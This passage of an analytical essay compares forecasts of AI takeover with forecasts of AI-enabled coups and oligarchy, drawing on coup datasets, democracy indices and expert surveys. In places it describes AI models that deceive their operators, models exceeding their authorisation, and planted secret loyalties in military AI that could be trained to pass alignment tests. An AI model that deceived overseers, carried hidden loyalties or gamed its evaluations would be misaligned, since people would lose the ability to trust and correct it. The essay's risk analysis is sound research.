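Takeover estimates have one clear advantage in evidence. Researchers can put an AI model in a situation where it would gain by deceiving its operators, run the test hundreds of times, and count how often it deceives them. They can then change its training and repeat the test. In 2025 and 2026, AI companies and outside investigators also documented incidents in which models went beyond what their operators had authorised. Both kinds of evidence bear on how hard alignment is and whether deployed systems will seek power. But the evidence is imperfect even on these questions because, as Carlsmith pointed out, a system with long-term goals might behave well for years until it no longer expected to be corrected.

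Researchers can test an AI model hundreds of times, but they can't do that with a president. Evidence about a leader's intentions consists mostly of what that leader has said and done under present conditions, when an attempt to seize power would probably fail. People planning a coup also have strong reasons to hide it, and AI may make hiding easier. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) points out that governments know little about the AI systems companies use internally, so a small group could use them to prepare a coup quickly and in secret. A lack of visible plotting would therefore be weak evidence that nobody is plotting.

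Institutions are hard to test too. On AXRP, Davidson described the thesis of Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, that soldiers in a coup mainly want to be on the winning side. Each soldier acts on what he expects the others to do, so plotters capture radio stations and announce that they have already won. Even if most soldiers support the government, the army can still side with the plotters if the soldiers don't know how many others share their view. A perfect survey of their loyalties would therefore not be enough to predict the outcome of a coup.

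Parts of the coup question can be tested, however. Researchers can check whether a model will help a user plan a power grab, and they can search it for secret loyalties. These checks could become more informative as armies automate. Davidson told Filan that a coup might succeed if 10 per cent of military AI systems were secretly loyal to the plotters and the other 90 per cent did nothing during a constitutional crisis. Researchers can measure how an AI system behaves in a simulated constitutional crisis, which they cannot do with a regiment.

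The people under suspicion may control the test. Davidson pointed out that employees who planted a secret loyalty in a model could train it to pass the company's alignment tests if they had access to the testing team's code. Even a test that nobody had rigged might show only that a robot follows the head of state's orders, and not whether the law allows this or whether anyone would object.

### How much of a takeover estimate is also judgment

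This supports the contrast for only part of the takeover argument. If experiments established beyond doubt that Carlsmith's first three premises were true, his figures would put the chance of catastrophe at 25 per cent, and the superforecasters' figures would put it at 0.5 per cent. The two estimates would still differ by a factor of fifty because the disagreement is about what happens after things start to go wrong, and no one has observed that at anything near the relevant scale.

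That later part of the argument depends on people and their institutions, just as a coup does. Carlsmith's explanation of his figure for a trillion dollars of damage cites warning signs that people might ignore, developers who vary in caution, and poor prospects for international coordination. Christiano's takeover figure also assumes that people will try to prevent it. In the discussion of his list, he guessed that the chance might be about 50 per cent instead of 22 with no policy effort at all, but conceded that "no policy effort" is hard to define.

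Estimates of AI takeover have no past AI takeovers to draw on either. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) offers the Chilean military coup of 1973 as a precedent for a sudden AI takeover.

Even the choice of a starting point is a matter of judgment. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a forum post about Carlsmith's report, objected that a 5 per cent chance of catastrophe means 95 per cent confidence that there won't be one, which seemed far too high. Carlsmith felt that his scenario was very specific and that visions of this type generally turn out wrong. The six premises don't show whether to start from danger and look for reasons to feel safe, as the commenter does, or to start from ordinary life and look for reasons to worry, as Carlsmith does.

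The two risks also affect each other, so neither can be estimated entirely separately. One of Carlsmith's anonymous reviewers complained that his framing neglects the correlation between catastrophes from misaligned AI and from human misuse, and suggested that misuse might provide early warnings that lead people to fix misalignment. Commenters on Forethought's report discussed how a successful coup would change the remaining risk of AI takeover. A forecaster who estimates the risk of AI takeover by assuming that power stays divided among many governments and companies has already made a judgment about coups.

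Takeover estimates therefore have better evidence for some of their inputs and a much better record of who disagrees about what. But these advantages apply only to estimates reached by working through the premises. Davidson, for example, offered his 10 per cent for takeover in passing, as a comparison, and when Filan asked him for reasons, he gave reasons for his coup estimate.

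## At what point does power count as concentrated?

One of Carlsmith's premises sets a threshold of a trillion dollars of damage, which people could roughly check. Forecasts of human power concentration rarely include a threshold like this. To compare such forecasts, people have to agree on how much power a group must hold, over how much of the world, how large a part AI must have played, and whether the result must be bad. People who expect exactly the same future can give very different probabilities if they disagree on any one of these.

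### When backsliding becomes a coup

Political scientists call the gradual weakening of democratic institutions backsliding. In the 80,000 Hours profile, Hadshar describes the line between backsliding and an executive coup as "blurry and political". A leader can remove limits on power one at a time, without any single step being obviously decisive, and supporters and opponents have reasons to draw the line in different places. A forecasting question about an executive coup therefore needs someone to rule on whether it happened, and the country's courts and newspapers may no longer be free to do so.

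An invented scenario in the profile shows how hard it can be to say when power became concentrated. In 2029 the US government puts all AI development under a council of officials and company executives, and a company called Apex gets three of the nine seats. By 2032 AI companies supply most federal tax revenue. When the president proposes to block a merger that would give one firm 60 per cent of the computing power behind American AI, the council's economic models predict disaster and the proposal is quietly dropped. By 2035 the executives could seize the council but don't need to, because their AI systems already steer its decisions. A forecaster could date the concentration of power to any of these three years, or say that it never happened because no one broke the constitution.

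Checking whether elections still take place is the most convenient test of concentrated power, but it could miss the outcome Hadshar fears. Zershaaneh Qureshi, who interviewed her for 80,000 Hours, objected that people would be outraged to lose political rights that earlier generations had fought for. Hadshar agreed, and said she doesn't really expect a country like the United States to take away the vote. She fears that voting will stop deciding much.

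### How V-Dem draws its lines

V-Dem, the democracy institute, draws such lines for most of the world every year. More than 4,200 scholars and other experts answer its questions. One question is whether a national election was free and fair, with five possible answers from 0 (fundamentally flawed) to 4 (only minor, mostly unintentional errors). A statistical model then adjusts for experts who are harsher or more lenient. V-Dem combines the results into indices that run from 0 to 1, each with a margin of error. Its electoral democracy index covers elections and the freedoms they depend on, and its liberal democracy index adds the rule of law, civil liberties, and checks on the government by courts and parliament.

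A separate scheme, Regimes of the World, uses these data to sort countries into four categories. *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026) gives the counts for the end of 2025.

| Category | Main test | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| Closed autocracy | No multiparty elections for the executive | 35 |
| Electoral autocracy | Multiparty elections, but not free and fair enough | 57 |
| Electoral democracy | Free and fair multiparty elections | 56 |
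| Liberal democracy | The same, plus effective checks on the executive and equal civil liberties | 31 |

Some countries score so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that the margin of error crosses it. Nord and colleagues count 13 democracies that could be autocracies and 8 autocracies that could be democracies, so the true number of democracies could be anywhere from 74 to 95. Some forecasting questions resolve on V-Dem's data, so a tiny difference in a score can decide whether a forecast was right.

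The United States dropped out of V-Dem's liberal democracy category in 2025, though the margin of error means it may still belong there. Largely because of this, the share of people in Western Europe and North America who live in liberal democracies fell from 82 to 42 per cent in a year. Nord and colleagues report that since 2000 only six countries have had a larger one-year fall on the liberal index, five through military coups and the sixth, Tunisia, through a self-coup. Yet the electoral parts of the American score stayed stable. The American case could therefore be called an executive coup, judging by the speed of the fall, or backsliding that voters can still reverse, judging by elections.

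V-Dem also tracks yearly changes of more than 0.01 on its electoral index, and counts them as an episode of autocratization or democratization if they add up to more than 0.1 within several years. This rule filters out noise, but it can give odd results after a seizure of power. In Russia and Türkiye, it counted autocratization as having ended because it had succeeded. In Tunisia, President Saïed carried out a self-coup in 2021 and then held elections that most parties boycotted. The return of elections raised the score enough for Tunisia to count as democratizing for a while. Nord and colleagues call this a "technical" recovery and say that the elections served to legitimise Saïed's rule.

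### Do expert judgments exaggerate the decline?

In *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), the political scientists Andrew Little and Anne Meng argued that the evidence for a worldwide decline of democracy relies too heavily on expert opinion. Five to ten experts usually answer each V-Dem question about a country in a given year, and on a typical scale their ratings differ from the average by almost a point. So Little and Meng turned to facts that any well-informed person should agree on, such as whether the ruling party lost an election.

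These facts showed little democratic decline up to about 2020. Ruling parties had been losing elections at much the same rate since the late 1990s, and winners' shares of votes and seats had, if anything, shrunk. Between 2000 and 2018, leaders reached the end of a term and could not legally run again in 234 cases. They made a serious attempt to get round the limit in 60 cases and succeeded in 34, with no clear trend over time. The record on press freedom was mixed, since governments jailed more journalists but fewer were murdered. Little and Meng combined most of their indicators into one index, and its average in 2020 was almost the highest it had ever been, while the averages of the expert-based scores had slipped. Weighting countries by population made the picture worse, but that result depended heavily on India and China.

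Little and Meng offered two explanations for the gap. Leaders may have switched to subtler methods that don't show up in election results. Alternatively, experts who read more news about dying democracies may all judge the same behaviour more severely than before. V-Dem's model can correct for one expert who is always harsh, but it treats each expert's standards as constant over time, so a shift shared by all of them could appear as a real decline. Little and Meng thought this bias probably explained at least part of the gap, though they could not rule out a decline that only expert judgment can detect.

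V-Dem researchers replied that they had tested their experts for growing pessimism and found no evidence of it. They also considered the contrast between objective and subjective data overblown, because coding supposedly plain facts involves hidden judgments. Little and Meng had themselves met a few elections in which it was hard to say whether the winner was the ruling party's candidate. Another suggestion was that coders based in the United States were caught in a media echo chamber. Gorokhovskaia (2024), research director of Freedom House, which publishes its own ratings, objected in *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure* that this didn't fit most of the organisation's analysts.

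*Measuring Backsliding with Observables* gave Little and Meng some support. It used observable indicators to estimate what the democracy scores should have been, and found no change or a modest decline. The Freedom House scores fitted those indicators especially badly. Little and Meng's response to their critics, *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), noted broad agreement on the facts. The remaining dispute was over why the two kinds of measure had diverged.

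None of this settles how to read the American score for 2025, which came later. But the same split appears within that one country, where the score for the legislature's power to constrain the president fell by a third while the electoral scores held steady. A guide to the available measures by Democratic Erosion (2025) notes that subjective measures are more open to bias, while objective ones can miss forms of erosion that are hard to measure. The second weakness is more serious for AI-enabled oligarchy, because in the future Hadshar described to Qureshi, ruling parties could keep losing elections at the normal rate, and Little and Meng's index would barely change.

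### Measuring oligarchy and control of AI

V-Dem's data cover part of what a measure of oligarchy would need. Its definition of electoral democracy requires elected officials to hold power in practice, and one of its five main indices, on egalitarian democracy, partly measures how equally people have access to power. Experts could therefore give a lower score to a country whose politicians merely carried out the wishes of a few AI executives.

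Experts can lower a country's score only if they notice that power has become concentrated. In the Apex scenario, AI systems under the executives' control filter the news, government briefings and the advice that citizens get. Experts who relied on the same channels might leave the score unchanged because the concentration of power had gone so far. V-Dem also scores countries, not companies, so a firm that gained power over thirty governments might appear in the data as thirty small, seemingly unrelated declines.

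Some things related to control of AI are easier to count, such as a company's share of computing power, its share of the taxes a government collects, or the number of people allowed to use its best models. These figures measure resources and access rather than control. A company with 60 per cent of a country's computing power might be under strict supervision, while one with 20 per cent might have built a secret loyalty into the army's AI systems. A measure that did for AI what V-Dem does for elections would need experts who know who can give the systems orders, change their training or switch them off. 80,000 Hours expects companies and governments to have strong incentives to conceal such things. Caplan, Clare and Davidson did not tie their probabilities to an index of oligarchy or of control over AI, so even a perfect index would not show whether the events they forecast had occurred.

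### How much of the world must a regime control?

The early version of Clare's profile gave odds of about 1 in 30,000 that a totalitarian regime would control the world indefinitely. In response, David Althaus, who has written about the dangers of malevolent leaders, agreed that such a regime was very unlikely to control all of humanity's future, or even most of it. But he thought it considerably more likely, "perhaps even more than 1%", that a totalitarian or fanatical regime would control a non-trivial share of the universe and cause astronomical suffering there indefinitely. He added that he hadn't thought much about the number.

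One per cent is 300 times as high as 1 in 30,000. Only part of the difference comes from replacing "the world" with "a non-trivial share". Althaus also broadened the event by including fanatical regimes that might not be totalitarian, and narrowed it by requiring enormous suffering. He also disagreed with Clare's expectation that other countries would unite against a totalitarian superpower, pointing out that autocracies often cooperate, as Germany, Italy and Japan did in the Second World War and as Russia, China, Iran, North Korea and Venezuela seem to do to some extent now.

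The wording of a question can greatly change the probability even when people agree about what will happen. Althaus guessed that autocracies produce 20 to 25 per cent of world output, and mentioned the naive extrapolation that a coalition of them might end up with the same share of the future. Someone certain of that extrapolation would give a probability of zero to totalitarian control of the world and 100 per cent to autocratic control of a non-trivial share. They would also give zero if the threshold were autocratic control of half the world.

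A question about shares also has to specify what the share is of. By V-Dem's count, autocracies made up 51 per cent of countries at the end of 2025 and had 74 per cent of the world's population. If Althaus's guess about output is right, these regimes fall short of a one-third threshold by wealth but far exceed it by population. His own wording refers to the universe, and nobody yet controls much beyond Earth, so an estimate also depends on whether today's strong regimes will be the ones that settle space.

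### What makes a seizure of power "AI-enabled"?

Suppose an elected government has been packing the courts and jailing journalists for six years. It then buys an AI system that recognises faces and reads messages, and uses it to find the organisers of a protest movement. The police arrest them, the protests collapse, and the government cancels the next election. The AI system contributed to this, but the government was already moving in that direction before buying it.

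To say whether AI enabled the outcome, a judge needs a view of what would have happened otherwise. Imagine a hundred governments in this position (the numbers are invented). Without AI, 60 of them would have succeeded in cancelling the election. With AI, 80 succeed, including all of the original 60. The number of AI-enabled seizures then depends on the test:

- If any use of AI is enough, there are 80.
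- If the seizure must have failed without AI, there are 20.
- If AI systems must have taken the place of human supporters, as in Forethought's account of AI-enabled coups, there may be none, since human police made the arrests. A judge could reply that the software replaced thousands of informers.

Under the second test, nobody could tell which 20 of the 80 governments to count. Observers would see 80 governments that used AI and succeeded, and could at best give each a one-in-four chance of owing its success to AI. The result also depends on when the question closes. If AI only brings a seizure of power forward from 2040 to 2034, it makes the difference for a question that closes in 2035 but not for one that closes in 2050.

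*From Democracies to Autocracies* (Sania, Ziosi and Barez, 2026) examines six real systems, including licence-plate readers in the United States, facial-recognition vans in Britain and a policing platform in China. Sania and colleagues found features that help authoritarian practices, such as weak oversight and the pooling of government data for policing, under both democratic and autocratic governments. They think AI can extend the reach of such practices, lower their cost and make it harder to hold anyone responsible, but does not originate them. Their study is good evidence that AI can contribute to these practices, but it can't show how often AI is decisive, because they chose only cases in which a government used AI and had no matching cases without it.

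Their definition of AI covers any machine-based system whose predictions or recommendations influence its surroundings. Under the loosest of the three tests, this definition would make nearly every future coup AI-enabled, since few governments or armies will do without such systems. Forethought is concerned with AI far more capable than licence-plate readers. Davidson's numbers for the United States raise a similar but smaller problem. If his 10 per cent includes the 2 per cent he expected without AI, AI accounts for only 8 points.

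### Would a benign oligarchy count?

Some people want a probability of power concentration because they want to know the chance of a catastrophe. Whether concentrated power would be a catastrophe depends on why political power matters. 80,000 Hours notes that on some philosophical views, justice and a say in political decisions are valuable in themselves. Permanent rule by a few would then be a grave loss even if everyone lived in comfort. On other views, political power matters only as protection against tyranny and other harms, and people would lose nothing under a dictator who could guarantee their welfare for ever.

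Someone with the second view still has to estimate how likely benign rule is. 80,000 Hours gives three reasons for hope, none of which it finds very convincing. AI might create so much wealth that rulers could make everyone rich at little cost to themselves. Rulers with nothing to fear would have less reason to censor or torture. And the people who end up in charge might have taken power reluctantly, for example to stop a race to build unsafe AI.

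The second reason also counts against benign rule, because a ruler who doesn't need to repress people doesn't need to please them either. 80,000 Hours thinks that people willing to seize power probably have other bad traits, and that even well-meaning rulers would be tempted to break their promises once nobody could punish them. Althaus worries especially about fanatics, whose ideologies typically forbid the questioning that might lead them to change course. These arguments make benign rule seem less likely than not, but they are about character, and no one has observed a ruler whose power was completely secure.

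A third possibility is a future that is pleasant but much worse than it could have been. A small group might impose its current values without ever examining them, which 80,000 Hours compares to making the moral blind spots of the Romans or the Victorians permanent. It concedes that rulers who cared about getting ethics right might reflect more than a divided world would, though they would draw on a narrower range of experience.

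Suppose a forecaster gives permanent oligarchy a 10 per cent chance and thinks 30 per cent of such oligarchies would be benign. The chance of catastrophe is then 10 per cent if disempowerment itself counts as a catastrophe and 7 per cent if only bad rule does. This choice changes the forecast much less than the choice of scope did, unless the forecaster is very optimistic about rulers.

### The end-state of AI takeover

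AI takeover has a sharper boundary than concentration of power if it means that AI systems kill everyone, because that outcome would be indisputable. But Carlsmith's fifth premise concerns nearly all humans losing power, and survivors could disagree about whether that had happened. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) defines permanent human disempowerment as the permanent loss of meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term direction and of any realistic means of regaining it. Under this definition, people might remain alive and prosperous. A judge would have to interpret "meaningful" and "realistic", much as a judge of oligarchy has to interpret "a few".

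The boundary is least clear in gradual disempowerment, in which people hand more and more decisions to AI systems until they can no longer take them back. This can happen without a rebellion or any single decisive incident. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that delegation alone doesn't amount to disempowerment, because people may keep the right to overrule the systems, the ability to replace them, and institutions that can revise the arrangement. All three could weaken slowly while formally remaining in place, as elections do in Hadshar's account of oligarchy. The superforecasters were also far less sure than Carlsmith that the result would be a disaster.

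Gradual disempowerment also overlaps with human power concentration. According to 80,000 Hours, the forces that could disempower all humans could instead disempower most of them and leave a few with a great deal of power. Suppose seven directors own the company whose AI systems run the economy and the army. They approve every major decision and have always followed the systems' advice. This is an extreme oligarchy if the directors could still replace the systems, but an AI takeover if an attempt to replace them would fail. Unless the directors try, nobody may know which it is.

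These ambiguities have little effect on takeover estimates that come mostly from scenarios of extinction or open revolt, or on coup estimates that come mostly from scenarios in which robots surround the presidential palace. The thresholds matter most to forecasters who, like Hadshar, think that power could gradually become concentrated while the institutions stay in place.

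## Can the history of coups and failed democracies supply a starting figure?

A coup that removes a sitting leader is easier to recognise than a gradual shift to oligarchy, and political scientists have counted such coups for decades. The base rate from those counts varies widely depending on which countries, years and events are included.

### Successful coups since 1950

In *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010*, Powell and Thyne (2011) presented a dataset, which they still update, of attempts by members of the elite to remove a leader. An attempt counts as successful if the plotters hold power for at least seven days. *Coups and regimes*, which uses the dataset, gives 491 attempts since 1950, of which 245 succeeded, in over 12,000 country-years. The average country therefore had about a 4 per cent chance of an attempt in any year and a 2 per cent chance of a successful one. At a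 steady 2 per cent a year, a country would have about a 45 per cent chance of at least one successful coup in thirty years.

Few countries are close to this average. Eleven countries account for 154 of the 491 attempts, led by Bolivia with 23 and Argentina with 20, while many others have never had a coup.

The starting figure also depends on the years chosen. Wikipedia's *Coup d'état* counts 457 attempts from 1950 to 2010, or seven to eight a year, with the most in the mid-1960s. *The World of Coups Since 1950* (Taylor, 2016) gives a total of around 475 from Powell and Thyne's dataset as of July 2016, which suggests only about three a year after 2010. A string of coups in Africa in the early 2020s then interrupted the decline. Powell and Thyne provisionally added an attempt in Niger on 29 August 2026 and warn that larger updates will soon bring substantial revisions.

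Other researchers count differently. The Cline Center, a social research institute at the University of Illinois, also records conspiracies thwarted before they became attempts, so it counts more people as having tried. In the slides for a 2024 lecture, *Democracy*, the political scientist Adam Przeworski counts 320 coups since the Second World War that changed who held power. That is 75 more than the successes in *Coups and regimes*. His count starts a few years earlier, but that probably explains only part of the difference.

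### Rich democracies

Davidson's 10 per cent concerns the United States, so a forecaster checking it would want a reference class of rich democracies. *Modernization* (Przeworski and Limongi, 1997) covers 135 countries from about 1950 to 1990 and records every year in which a democracy gave way to a dictatorship, by a coup or otherwise. It measures income per head in 1985 dollars, adjusted for price differences between countries.

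| Income per head | Democracies that fell | Years of democracy | Rate per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to $1,000 | 9 | 72 | 12.5% |
| $1,001–2,000 | 14 | 245 | 5.7% |
| $2,001–4,000 | 12 | 334 | 3.6% |
| $4,001–6,000 | 3 | 220 | 1.4% |
| $6,001–7,000 | 1 | 121 | 0.8% |
| Above $7,000 | 0 | 619 | 0% |

The richest democracy to fall was Argentina, whose income per person was $6,055 in 1975. Thirty-two democracies spent a total of 736 years above that level, and all of them survived. Income per person in the United States was about $18,000 in 1990.

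Przeworski and Limongi suggest that people in rich countries have less reason to fight for a dictatorship. The winner would get all of the country's income instead of a share, but extra income is worth less to people who are already rich. The fight would also destroy factories and other capital, which a rich country takes longer to rebuild.

The pattern has mostly held since then. Przeworski (2021), in *The US 2020 Election and Learning from History*, counted about 1,300 further years in 40 democracies richer than Argentina had been. He found one collapse, in Thailand in 2014, at an income only slightly above Argentina's. Venezuela may be another, but scholars disagree about whether and when its democracy ended. *Why Democracies Survive*, an analysis of the years 1920 to 2019, identifies Turkey as an outlier but still describes affluent democracies as very likely to endure.

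The link between economic development and democracy looks weaker within some regions. Mainwaring and Pérez-Liñán, in *Level of Development and Democracy*, found that development had only a modest effect on democracy in Latin America. In a later study they found no link there between development and democratic survival. Treisman (2021), in *Is democracy in danger?*, reanalysed the data from that study and found a link once he left out two of the twenty countries, Argentina and Uruguay.

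### What 736 quiet years can show

The risk could be above zero even though the record contains no collapses. Suppose that every rich democracy has the same chance *p* of falling each year, and that what happens in one year or country has no effect on any other. The chance of 736 years without a collapse is (1 − *p*)⁷³⁶. At a *p* of 0.41 per cent, that chance is only 5 per cent, so any higher value fits the record badly. Statisticians call 0.41 per cent the 95 per cent upper bound on *p*. For *n* years without an event, the bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A rate of 0.41 per cent a year comes to between 11 and 12 per cent over thirty years.

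A forecaster who wants a best guess rather than an upper limit can use Laplace's rule of succession. The rule initially treats every value of *p* between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then updates on the record. After *n* years without an event, the estimate for the next year is 1/(*n* + 2). Here the estimate is 1 in 738, or about 0.14 per cent a year, which gives about 4 per cent over thirty years.

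The zero depends partly on where Przeworski and Limongi drew the income line. They set it at the income of the richest democracy that had fallen, which guarantees that no collapse lies above it. A line at $6,000 would have given one collapse in 740 years, and a line at $5,000 two in 853, or a nearly 7 per cent chance of collapse over thirty years. Adding the 1,300 later years, with Thailand as the only collapse above the original line, gives one in about 2,000 years, or 1.5 per cent over thirty. If Venezuela and Turkey also count, the figure is a little over 4 per cent.

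These calculations treat each year as a separate test, which exaggerates how much evidence there is. Skeptonomics' *Data Doesn't Rule Out Democratic Backsliding in the US* applied the same methods to democracies more than 50 years old, which had lasted 1,076 years between them without a breakdown. The blogger pointed out that the same president usually governs for at least four years, and that a recession can hit many countries at once. If each of the 25 old democracies counts as a single observation, Laplace's rule gives 3.7 per cent a year instead of 0.1. He rejected both extremes and settled on 0.2 to 1 per cent a year, which is 6 to 26 per cent over thirty years, but admitted he had no good way of choosing within that range.

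### Much smaller numbers from statistical models

Przeworski has published figures that are thousands of times lower. His statistical model estimates the chance that elections break down, based on a country's income and how often power has passed peacefully between parties. For the United States in 2020, it gave a chance of about 1 in 1 billion. In *The American Exceptionalism* (2020), he had put it at 1 in 1.6 million elections.

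Nobody can measure a probability as small as 1 in 1 billion from a few hundred cases. Przeworski's data include only 18 unbroken runs of elections with more than six peaceful changes of party, and none had ended in a breakdown. From that record, Laplace's rule would give a 1 in 20 chance that the next such run ends in one. That figure covers a whole run of many elections, but this explains only a small part of the gap between 1 in 20 and 1 in 1 billion. Most of the gap comes from the shape of the model's curve, which Przeworski fitted mainly to poorer and newer democracies and then extended to a country with 22 peaceful changes of party.

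Treisman's models also take account of economic growth and how democratic a country's neighbours are. Good Authority, a website where political scientists write for the public, gives his estimate for the United States in 2016 as less than 1 in 3,000 a year, or under 1 per cent over thirty years. The same model puts the risk in Germany in 1932 at 78 times the American figure and in Chile in 1972 at 203 times. Chile's estimated risk was therefore still less than 7 per cent, and its democracy fell the following year. A model of this kind can rank countries sensibly and still give a low probability to a collapse that is only months away.

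Przeworski himself has become doubtful. After the American election of 2020, the loser refused to concede and a crowd invaded Congress, and he knew of no similar event in any other rich democracy with a long record of peaceful transfers. In February 2025, in *Two days in Adam Przeworski's Diary*, he again calculated a tiny chance that American democracy would die, this time 1 in 1.8 million country-years, but then wrote that neither his theory nor his statistics equipped him to understand what was happening.

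| Starting point | Chance over thirty years |
|---|---|
| Successful coup, average country since 1950 | about 45% |
| Fall of a democracy at any income, 1950–1990 | 52% |
| Fall of a rich democracy, upper bound from 736 years | 11–12% |
| Fall of a rich democracy, Laplace's rule from 736 years | 4% |
| Fall of a rich democracy, one collapse in about 2,000 years | 1.5% |
| Fall of American democracy, Treisman's model | under 1% |
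| Fall of American democracy, Przeworski's model | 0.002% |

### Coups by people already in office

Executive coups don't appear in Powell and Thyne's data, because nobody removes the leader. *Coups and regimes* lists 13 attempts and no successes in Venezuela, for instance, yet Davidson chose Venezuela on AXRP as the best example of an executive coup carried through from beginning to end.

Treisman sorted 195 democratic breakdowns by how they happened. Under the widely used Polity classification, which goes back to the early 1800s, coups caused 44 per cent and incumbent leaders caused 49 per cent. Under Freedom House's ratings, which start in 1972, the shares were 23 and 76 per cent. Incumbents now cause more breakdowns than coups do, which he attributes to a steep fall in coups rather than an unusual number of power grabs by incumbents.

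It is less clear that wealth protects a democracy from its own leaders. In Treisman's models using Polity's ratings, a doubling of income was associated with about a 40 per cent lower risk of a coup and about a one-third lower risk of a takeover by incumbents. With Freedom House's ratings, neither link was statistically significant. *Income inequality and the erosion of democracy in the twenty-first century* (Rau and Stokes, 2024) found that economic inequality was one of the strongest predictors of democratic erosion, and that even rich, old democracies are vulnerable if they are very unequal. Treisman found no link between inequality and democratic breakdown. Both findings could be right, since a democracy can erode for years without breaking down.

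Little and Meng's data on term limits show more directly how often sitting leaders try to stay in power. In about a quarter of cases where a leader could not legally run again, the leader seriously tried to get round the limit. Staying on isn't necessarily a coup, because a leader may change the constitution and then win a fair election. Still, a forecaster who starts from these cases will consider executive power grabs much less rare than one who starts from 736 quiet years.

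### The long run of history

A forecaster who looks back further gets a much gloomier answer. In his lecture slides, Przeworski calls choosing governments by elections "a speck in human history". States have existed for about five thousand years, and rulers have regularly lost elections and stepped down for only about two hundred of those years.

Ben Garfinkel, a reviewer of Carlsmith's report, has used this long record to argue that democracy may be a passing phase. He gave a roughly 4-in-5 chance that in future a substantially smaller share of people will live under a proper democracy than do today. The estimate assumes that people still exist and make at least some important political decisions. He warned that he hadn't thought the number through rigorously.

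Besides the historical record, Garfinkel relies on the argument that automation will reduce people's political leverage. His figure of 4 in 5 also covers futures in which AI has not transformed society, where that argument matters much less, and he had not worked out how likely each kind of future was. So the figure can't serve as an estimate of what AI will do to democracy. It also doesn't depend on coups, since democracy's share of the world's population could fall just because autocracies' populations grew faster.

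Data from the late twentieth century can support nearly the opposite forecast. Przeworski and Limongi found that in wealthy countries about 5.7 per cent of dictatorships became democracies each year, while only about 0.2 per cent of democracies became dictatorships. If those rates continued indefinitely, about 96 per cent of wealthy countries would eventually be democracies. The choice between the two forecasts depends on whether the last two centuries were a lucky exception or a lasting change. If democracy spread because rulers came to need educated, productive citizens, and AI ends that need, the earlier centuries may become the better guide.

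### Past coups needed people

The main objection to all these base rates is that earlier plotters needed other people's cooperation, which AI might make unnecessary. Eschenauer-Engler and Herre (2026), in *Coup leaders*, found that soldiers led most coups between 1950 and 2020 and civilians led only a small number, so the head of an AI company would be an unusual coup leader. Plotters also needed cooperation after seizing power. On AXRP, Davidson described a coup in Ghana after which discontent was so widespread that the soldiers handed power back to a more democratic government.

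AI could also weaken the protection that wealth has given democracies. Przeworski and Limongi argue that fighting for dictatorship is unattractive in a rich country partly because the fight destroys so much, but an AI-enabled coup might destroy very little. Later work by Przeworski and two co-authors implies that losers stop accepting election results when the difference between winning and losing is larger than the damage from a violent conflict. If people believed that the next government would control superhuman AI and might never leave office, that difference would be enormous.

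The source of the wealth may matter too. Przeworski and Limongi left out six countries that got at least half their income from oil, and *Why Democracies Survive* limits its optimistic conclusion to countries whose wealth comes from industry rather than oil or minerals. One common explanation for the difference is that a government with plenty of oil money doesn't need to bargain with its citizens over taxes. A government that got most of its revenue from two or three AI companies would be in a similar position, so it might belong with the oil states, however rich and democratic it had been before.

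This makes it risky to extend the income models into a period of rapid AI progress. If AI made the United States ten times richer, a model based on income would put the risk of breakdown even closer to zero, just when Davidson expects the risk to be greatest. Przeworski compares this kind of failure to climate change, where thousands of years of temperature records can stop being a guide once the temperature passes a tipping point.

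The record is still useful, because AI would not change every part of a coup at once. About half of all past attempts succeeded, so even if AI made every attempt succeed, the worldwide rate of successful coups would only double, from 2 to 4 per cent a year, unless more people tried. More people probably would try if they expected to win, so the rate could rise above 4 per cent. But a forecaster who predicts a tenfold increase has to explain why so many more people would try. This reasoning is weaker for rich democracies, where so few people have attempted coups that nobody can tell whether the rest lacked the desire or only the opportunity.

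History also shows how strongly institutions can resist a seizure of power. According to Przeworski, the party in power in the United States has lost a presidential election and handed over power peacefully 22 times since 1800, and even in 2021 the winner took office. As long as human officials and soldiers do most of the work of government, someone planning a coup will face the same kind of resistance. Base rates are therefore a better guide to the next few years than to a time when governments and armies run mainly on AI.

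Davidson's 2 per cent for the United States without AI is well within the range of historical figures for rich democracies, but no count of past coups can confirm or refute his increase to 10 per cent.

### Reference classes for AI takeover

One researcher has tried a similar exercise for AI takeover, collecting dozens of reference classes that might indicate what superhuman AI would do. They include the fate of other species when a more capable one appears, the record of earlier inventions that seemed threatening, the share of resources that governments and companies control, and the rate of serious defects in consumer products. His estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2070 ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6, depending on how he combined and interpreted these classes. His range for AI control over the resources humans now hold was 5 to 60 per cent.

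The researcher explained to a reader that the second range, 5 to 60 per cent, estimates how much of civilisation's future value will depend on what AI systems do. This is different from the probability of a takeover, because people might still be telling the systems what to do. A dictator who ran a country through obedient AI would count towards the range, as would a democracy that used AI for nearly everything.

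His results also depend on how he averaged his figures. For the share of resources that a newly dominant species captures, the ordinary weighted average was about 6 per cent. The geometric mean, which gives very small values much more influence, was 0.014 per cent, over 400 times lower. He called the exercise rough and encouraged readers to adjust the results by intuition.

Forecasters of AI takeover have evidence from experiments on AI models that coup forecasters lack, but coup forecasters have better evidence for base rates. They can argue about which of 491 coup attempts are relevant, while takeover forecasters have to argue about whether humans facing superhuman AI are more like mammoths facing humans or customers buying a car that might be faulty.

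## What have expert surveys asked?

There are no past AI-enabled coups from which to estimate a rate, but researchers can ask experts how likely one is. In surveys since 2022, thousands of AI researchers have estimated the probability that AI will wipe out humanity or permanently disempower it. For the danger from authoritarian rulers, the same surveys asked only how much concern it deserved. Two surveys from 2026 include probabilities for outcomes involving political power, but neither outcome is an AI-enabled coup.

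### Probabilities for extinction, concern about dictators

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed people who publish at leading AI venues. For the October 2023 survey, described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), Grace, Stewart and colleagues wrote to researchers who had published at any of six venues in the previous year. They received 2,778 replies, from 15 per cent of those with working addresses. In the peer-reviewed version, Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, which is reassuring, although people with strong views about AI could still have been keener to answer.

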